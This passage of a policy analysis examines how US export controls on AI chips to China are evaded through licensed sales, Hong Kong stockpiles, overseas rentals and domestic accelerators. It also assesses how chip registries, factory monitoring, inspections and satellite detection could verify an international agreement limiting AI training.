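The tariff raises the price of a $30,000 chip to $37,500. The university's price was about $65,000, so a licensed buyer would save around $28,000 per chip. Companies and universities that cannot get a licence will still pay a premium, and they are often the main targets of the controls.

The United States has approved the sale of many AI chips to China. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy could let China buy just under a million H200s. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites House committee records showing that the Commerce Department cleared the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD accelerators to companies in China in the six months to May 2026. That is nearly twice Epoch's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025.

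Few of these chips are running in mainland China, because Beijing also has to approve them. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing approved some purchases only if companies also bought Chinese chips, in a 70:30 ratio. The first H200s arrived in August 2026 for ByteDance and Tencent, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware adds that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them.

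AsiaOne reports that several large internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months. In July, The Information reported that China's total approvals might total fewer than 200,000. At $30,000 each, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are worth about $18 billion.

The legal route has therefore done little to lower prices so far, and the Hong Kong stock may have given smugglers a new opportunity. Three people told Reuters that small numbers of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. This smuggling evades China's import limits more than US export controls, since US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. Sending an H200 to an unapproved user would still break the terms of its licence, but pings would be unlikely to reveal it, because they can locate a chip to within about 32 km at best and Hong Kong borders Shenzhen.

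Factory records would count these H200s correctly, but a count limited to 3 nm and 2 nm would miss them because Hopper chips use an older process. The records could also help BIS check the 50% cap, which depends on how many comparable chips went to each country, but the destinations would have to come from Nvidia's sales records.

The TSMC shortage affects evasion more directly through the condition on foundry capacity than through prices. The fuller TSMC's lines are, the harder it is for an honest applicant to certify that an H200 order will not take capacity from US users. If BIS refuses licences for that reason, some demand will move to smugglers or to data centres abroad.

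### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia without smuggling any chips. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, told AFP that GPUs could be in Johor, Malaysia, "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", according to China Money Network. White House adviser Michael Kratsios has said that the Chinese AI company Moonshot got access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Crawford cites a CBS report that two companies operating in Malaysia, Megaspeed and Aolani, provide cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance.

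Renting abroad should limit how much Chinese companies will pay for smuggled servers. If it runs constantly for three years, a B300 server bought for $3.4 million costs about $16 per GPU-hour before electricity and staff, compared with just under $3 at the US price. A company that could rent B300s abroad for $10 per GPU-hour would have little reason to buy smuggled ones, unless it needed to keep its data or models in China. The November quotes suggest that many buyers could not rent enough, which fits Downing's conclusion that capacity to rent abroad was running short.

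The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted against renting on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster, the new licence requirement applies to anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It also covers chips already abroad if someone later transfers them for such use.

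BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it has a TPP of about 16,000, and about 750 H100s reach the threshold. Those chips would need at least four years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule covers clusters much smaller than those companies use to train the largest models.

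A customer could try to stay under the threshold by renting from several data centres. In February, some members of Tang and Tran's working group warned that if a company can split its work among ten clusters, the threshold may have to be ten times lower than the size that worries regulators. Ten clusters of 750 H100s each could do 10²⁶ operations in about five months. The rule addresses this by adding up the computing power of data centres that share resources or balance work over a network. Unconnected clusters would be of little use for training one large model, but each could run finished models for users.

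Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS's threshold is much stricter than Nvidia's 51% requirement. A neocloud with 10,000 H100s could stay within Nvidia's limit while Chinese customers used more than 4,000 of them, but it would exceed BIS's threshold at about 750.

Chinese ownership of US companies may be a weak point in the rule, which exempts qualifying US-headquartered companies from the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Crawford cites a CBS report that two California buyers of Nvidia's most advanced chips are Chinese-owned and that some such firms have leased out or resold chips. BIS will need to trace ownership to keep buyers like these from using the exemption.

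Neither factory records nor pings would detect any of this, because the chips are where they should be. The best evidence is in the cloud company's records. Tang and Tran point out that cloud companies already measure customers' use for billing and can cut off access immediately. Some Chinese customers have hidden behind intermediaries, so a regulator would also need to know who was really paying.

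In February, Tang and Tran predicted that tighter limits on renting could push Chinese companies to buy hardware, including smuggled hardware. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers put thousands of B300s on the market after the rule took effect, and that the vendor GPU Mart attributed a surge in sales to the rule. A Shenzhen trader said he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

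This fits the prediction, but the evidence is early and comes from people with chips to sell. The price increase from $2.8 million to $3.4 million during November also compares one quote with the top of a range. If the sellers include overseas cloud companies that have lost their Chinese customers, the rule may have increased both the supply of B300s to smugglers and the demand for them.

The rule may still reduce China's total computing power. Crawford cites a Reuters report that the limits could delay some Chinese AI models and lengthen the time between major updates, which would not happen if smuggled chips could easily replace rented ones. It is harder for a smuggler to move a server across borders than for a neocloud to open an account.

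### Accelerators made in China

Chinese companies can also buy accelerators made in China. Huawei is the best-known designer, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes dies for its Ascend accelerators. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that just under a million H200s would be more than twice China's 2026 output of comparable accelerators, which puts that output below about 500,000.

The estimate dates from early in the year and depends on which Chinese chips count as comparable to an H200. Including weaker accelerators would raise it.

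High prices for Nvidia chips make Chinese accelerators more attractive, and so do Beijing's import limits. But the price of an H200 server would not have tripled if Chinese chips had met the demand, although the headline of James's August article describes them as cornering the Chinese market. According to AsiaOne, the H200 has capabilities that Chinese chips still lack, and Beijing wants companies to use domestic processors mainly for running finished models.

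Verification at TSMC would not detect chips made by SMIC. SMIC has no reason to report its production to a registry that supports American controls, and customs cannot count accelerators that never leave China. Outsiders would have to estimate SMIC's output from chipmaking equipment, teardowns and memory supply.

HBM is the most useful of these while Chinese accelerators depend on foreign supplies. If Chinese factories made 500,000 accelerators like the Ascend 910B each year, the HBM stacks that Samsung reportedly sent to China in December 2024 would last more than three years. Newer Ascend chips use more memory, so the stacks would run out sooner. As the stockpile shrinks, inspectors could compare Huawei's output with known HBM supplies, but this check will weaken if Chinese memory makers learn to produce enough HBM themselves.

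A high AI share at TSMC would not change any of this. If the controls and the shortage push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, a growing share of the world's accelerators will come from factories that do not report, however easy it becomes to count TSMC's output.

### Older and less powerful chips

Some Chinese buyers have settled for chips weak enough to comply with the export rules. Reuters reported in October 2026, according to AsiaOne, that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards for over $35 billion, or about $11,700 a card. The order is five times as large as the stock of H200s in Hong Kong, though each card is less powerful.

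Factory records would include the chips in these workstation and gaming cards, but a count of accelerators might not. The cards normally use ordinary graphics memory and no CoWoS packaging, so inspectors at HBM makers and CoWoS plants would never see them. A foundry would probably record the wafers as graphics chips. The cards are legal to export, but an inspector trying to measure how much AI computing power China was buying would get too low a figure.

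Gaming cards raise the same difficulty. James's June article reports that Chinese buyers were converting them for AI work, a use that neither Nvidia nor TSMC could identify from the chip. A higher AI share might reduce these conversions, because it leaves fewer advanced wafers for gaming chips. But much of the supply for conversion would be cards that people already own.

The same article reports that servers with Nvidia's A100, a GPU then about five years old, had tripled in price in China to as much as $82,000. A factory registry started now would not include these chips, which left the factory years ago and have often changed hands since. A count of leading-edge wafers would not have included them even when they were new, because TSMC made the A100 on its 7 nm process.

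## Would it help rival states verify an agreement on AI?

AI's dominance of leading-edge output would make it easier for rival states to check what declared factories produce. It would not reveal secret factories or help find the millions of accelerators made before an agreement began. The old accelerators are the harder problem, because a state could break some of the limits researchers have proposed with only a few thousand hidden chips.

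### Enforcing a law and checking a rival

Under American law, BIS can demand Nvidia's sales records and act on intelligence it never shares. But in an agreement between the United States and China, each government would have to convince the other that it was complying, and evidence from its own companies would do little to help. Nvidia puts the keys into its GPUs, so Chinese officials would have to trust an American company whose chips they have already questioned. American officials would be just as wary of reports from Huawei.

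A government could also secretly break an agreement, and it would control the customs officers and police that smugglers have to hide from. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that such a state might spend billions of dollars to get around the checks.

Some of the chips and factories would be in countries that neither rival controls. The most useful production records belong to Taiwan's TSMC. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so Taiwan might refuse to admit Chinese inspectors to TSMC's factories. But a chip count that only Americans had seen would not satisfy Beijing.

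Proving compliance can also give away secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford. If an army lets inspectors see where its accelerators are, its rival learns what to attack. BIS doesn't have this problem with export controls, because it doesn't have to show American clusters to anyone.

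### Declarations, factory monitoring and inspections

The fullest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

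Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. It would give an international body a register of the chips, listing their types, quantities, locations and serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval.

Inspectors would follow new accelerators from the HBM and logic factories through packaging and shipping to installation at a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

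Scher and Thiergart describe two approaches to tracking chips. One combines a registry with physical inspections. Inspectors visit declared data centres, look for a random sample of the listed chips, and leave cameras to show whether anyone removes any chips. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

Random sampling works well for detecting large removals of chips. If a data centre has 10,000 registered accelerators and the operator has removed 500, inspectors who look for 100 randomly chosen serial numbers have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator has removed only 100, the chance is 63%. Sampling the register cannot detect chips that were never registered.

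Harack and colleagues think regularly inspecting every accelerator would be infeasible. They would have inspectors check each site thoroughly once, then return at random times or when something changes. Nuclear inspectors already work on a similar scale. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place.

The other approach is for chips to report their own locations, for example by pings. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that on-chip mechanisms secure enough for this were at least two years away. Those two years have passed, and in April 2026 Ansari still rated attestation that can withstand a hostile state as being in the research stage. Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress by late 2025 and expected the work to take another two to five years.

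### Why rivals may prefer separate devices

Rival states would still have reason to distrust even a well-designed on-chip mechanism. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. A Chinese buyer could therefore never be certain that an American accelerator had no hidden circuit, and an American inspector could not be certain that a Huawei chip's reports were accurate.

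Harack and colleagues therefore favour separate verification devices, for instance in the network equipment that connects accelerators. These devices don't need leading-edge processes, so the two countries could make them together in an older factory. Each device would record a cryptographic commitment to the data passing through it, a short code that anyone who later sees the data can use to confirm that it hasn't changed. The operator would then reveal selected data inside a neutral data centre that both countries built and guarded, where software would check it against the rules.

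They think engineers might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months, but they also list open questions about cost and large-scale use. I would treat several months as a best case.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine six layers of verification: on-chip functions, network devices, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. They argue that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance alone. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers, though, until researchers make substantial progress. The measures that rely on people are ready sooner, but their value depends on how many staff know about a violation and how loyal they are.

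### How to Catch a GPU

The July 2026 paper by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asks where these plans would fail. It divides verification into three tasks:

- preventing monitored chips from breaking the rules
- making sure that new chips go to monitored sites
- finding chips that are already hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Six included tracking chip production, but only three included inspections of chip factories and two included export controls on chipmaking equipment. The proposals dealt mostly with chips already under monitoring.

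The paper concludes that tracking new chips is feasible today, since so few companies make accelerators, HBM and lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Monitoring known chips is also manageable, because inspectors can cut the power to a site as a last resort.

Verification is weakest at detecting hidden chips. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment large enough for satellites to see. One equivalent to 1,000 H100s has cooling units that look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one equivalent to 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

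Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state is hiding its sites, even ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic, since their plan has governments registering every cluster above 1,000 H100e within ten days. That might work when a government wants to find the chips, but it is much less believable when the government itself is hiding them.

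A state could also split its chips across many sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s in 20 data centres of 5,000 each, which would train a model together over long-distance links. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, too little for the satellite test to detect.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only accelerators, not gaming cards, and ignore legal and commercial obstacles. They also do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the main difference between a treaty and export controls. Their 10,000-chip limit for satellite detection comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

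### What AI's share adds

AI's share of output affects only one of the three tasks, tracking new chips. As in ordinary material accounting, the fewer other chips are made, the harder it is to disguise accelerators among them.

A high AI share could matter more between rivals than it does for BIS, because a rival may get only totals and no customer records. If a declared factory made a million wafers a year and public sales figures could not explain 40,000 of its non-AI wafers, the gap would be 29% of its non-AI output at an 86% AI share but only 10% at a 60% share. A rival might attribute a 10% gap to errors in the sales figures.

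AI's dominance of leading-edge output helps less if inspectors can see the chips. Scher and colleagues say that today's accelerators are easy to tell from phone chips by their HBM and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. An inspector at the packaging plant would not need to rely on the factory's product mix to identify AI chips.

A treaty could also take away much of the advantage by reducing AI's share of leading-edge output. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow limits on annual AI chip production. If a limit cut AI from 860,000 wafers to 200,000 and phone and PC chips took up the freed capacity, a secret order of 20,000 wafers would fall from 14% of non-AI output to 2.5%.

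For accelerators made in China, the relevant figure would be AI's share of output on SMIC's lines, and China would have to declare those lines and open them to inspectors.

### Secret factories and lithography machines

The best safeguard against a secret leading-edge factory is ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Tom's Hardware lists Intel, Micron, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC as the companies that have installed them. Each current machine draws up to 1,170 kilowatts, about as much as a data centre with 1,000 H100s.

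An inspector could compare ASML's delivery records with the machines on each factory floor. There are few to check, since ASML makes about 70 a year, according to *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), a summary of an interview with Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis. Patel estimates that supplying a gigawatt of AI computing takes 3.5 machines. If he means 3.5 machines working for a year, one missing machine could supply about 290 megawatts a year, enough for 29 data centres of the size that satellites can reliably find. The machine would still need the rest of a chip factory around it.

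Scher and Thiergart expected such tracking to prevent secret production for years. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that a secret factory could not make frontier chips today. They add that a factory would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

EUV tracking does not cover every accelerator, because older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can make 7 nm chips by exposing the same layer several times. The Council on Foreign Relations says that equipment controls have kept SMIC, which makes Huawei's accelerators, at 7 nm. A treaty that limits total computing power would have to cover those chips too, since a state could make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

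China is also starting to make its own lithography machines, which would not appear in ASML's records. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reports that a state-backed company in Shanghai has begun producing advanced DUV machines, with the first due at SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers this year. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at about five machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML.

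Chinese EUV machines are further away. James reports that a prototype exists but has made no chips. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes a light source, one component of an EUV machine, that is three to five years from mass production. Jo (2026) is also cautious about Chinese claims of a breakthrough in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. ASML's records should therefore remain a nearly complete list of working EUV machines until about 2030.

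### Accelerators made before the agreement

Even perfect monitoring of factories would miss accelerators made before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace most of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million might stay unaccounted for.

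Suppose that an agreement starts tomorrow, and inspectors count every new accelerator without a single error. Treat each old chip as an H100 doing about 10¹⁵ useful training operations a second. Then

time to reach the limit = limit ÷ (hidden chips × 10¹⁵).

The table uses two limits. Scher and colleagues propose 10²⁴ operations, and two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would allow up to 10²⁷.

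| Old chips located | Chips still hidden | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 million | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 99% | 202,000 | 83 minutes | 57 days |
| 99.9% | 20,200 | 14 hours | 19 months |
| 99.995% | 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |

These times underestimate how long chips scattered among many owners would take, because those chips could not all work on one model at full speed. But a state that had collected only 1,000 of them in one building could exceed the stricter limit in under two weeks. Under the looser limit, locating 99.9% of the old chips would be nearly good enough. So the choice of limit matters more here than any improvement in factory records.

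New production can make the problem look smaller than it is. If factories made another 10 million accelerators and inspectors counted them all, the missing share of all chips would fall from 5% to just over 3%, but the same million chips would still be missing.

Smuggled chips would be especially hard to verify. ChinaTalk calls China's total computing power an unanswered question, and CNAS estimated that smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024. Epoch's estimate for all smuggling through 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. If China declared 400,000 H100e of smuggled chips, the United States could not tell whether that was the full total or only a quarter of it. The Chinese government might not know either, since the buyers had good reason to keep quiet.

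Old chips wear out, but better training methods partly offset this. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a hidden cluster could train an equally capable model in a ninth of the time after two years. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on AI methods partly for this reason.

Governments could shrink the problem by starting factory records before they reach an agreement. Suppose complete records begin in January 2027, an agreement follows three years later, and the world's AI computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. Chips made before the records began would then provide at most 3% of the total in 2030. Without the records, inspectors in 2030 would have to trace a stock with about 36 times the computing power of the January 2027 stock.
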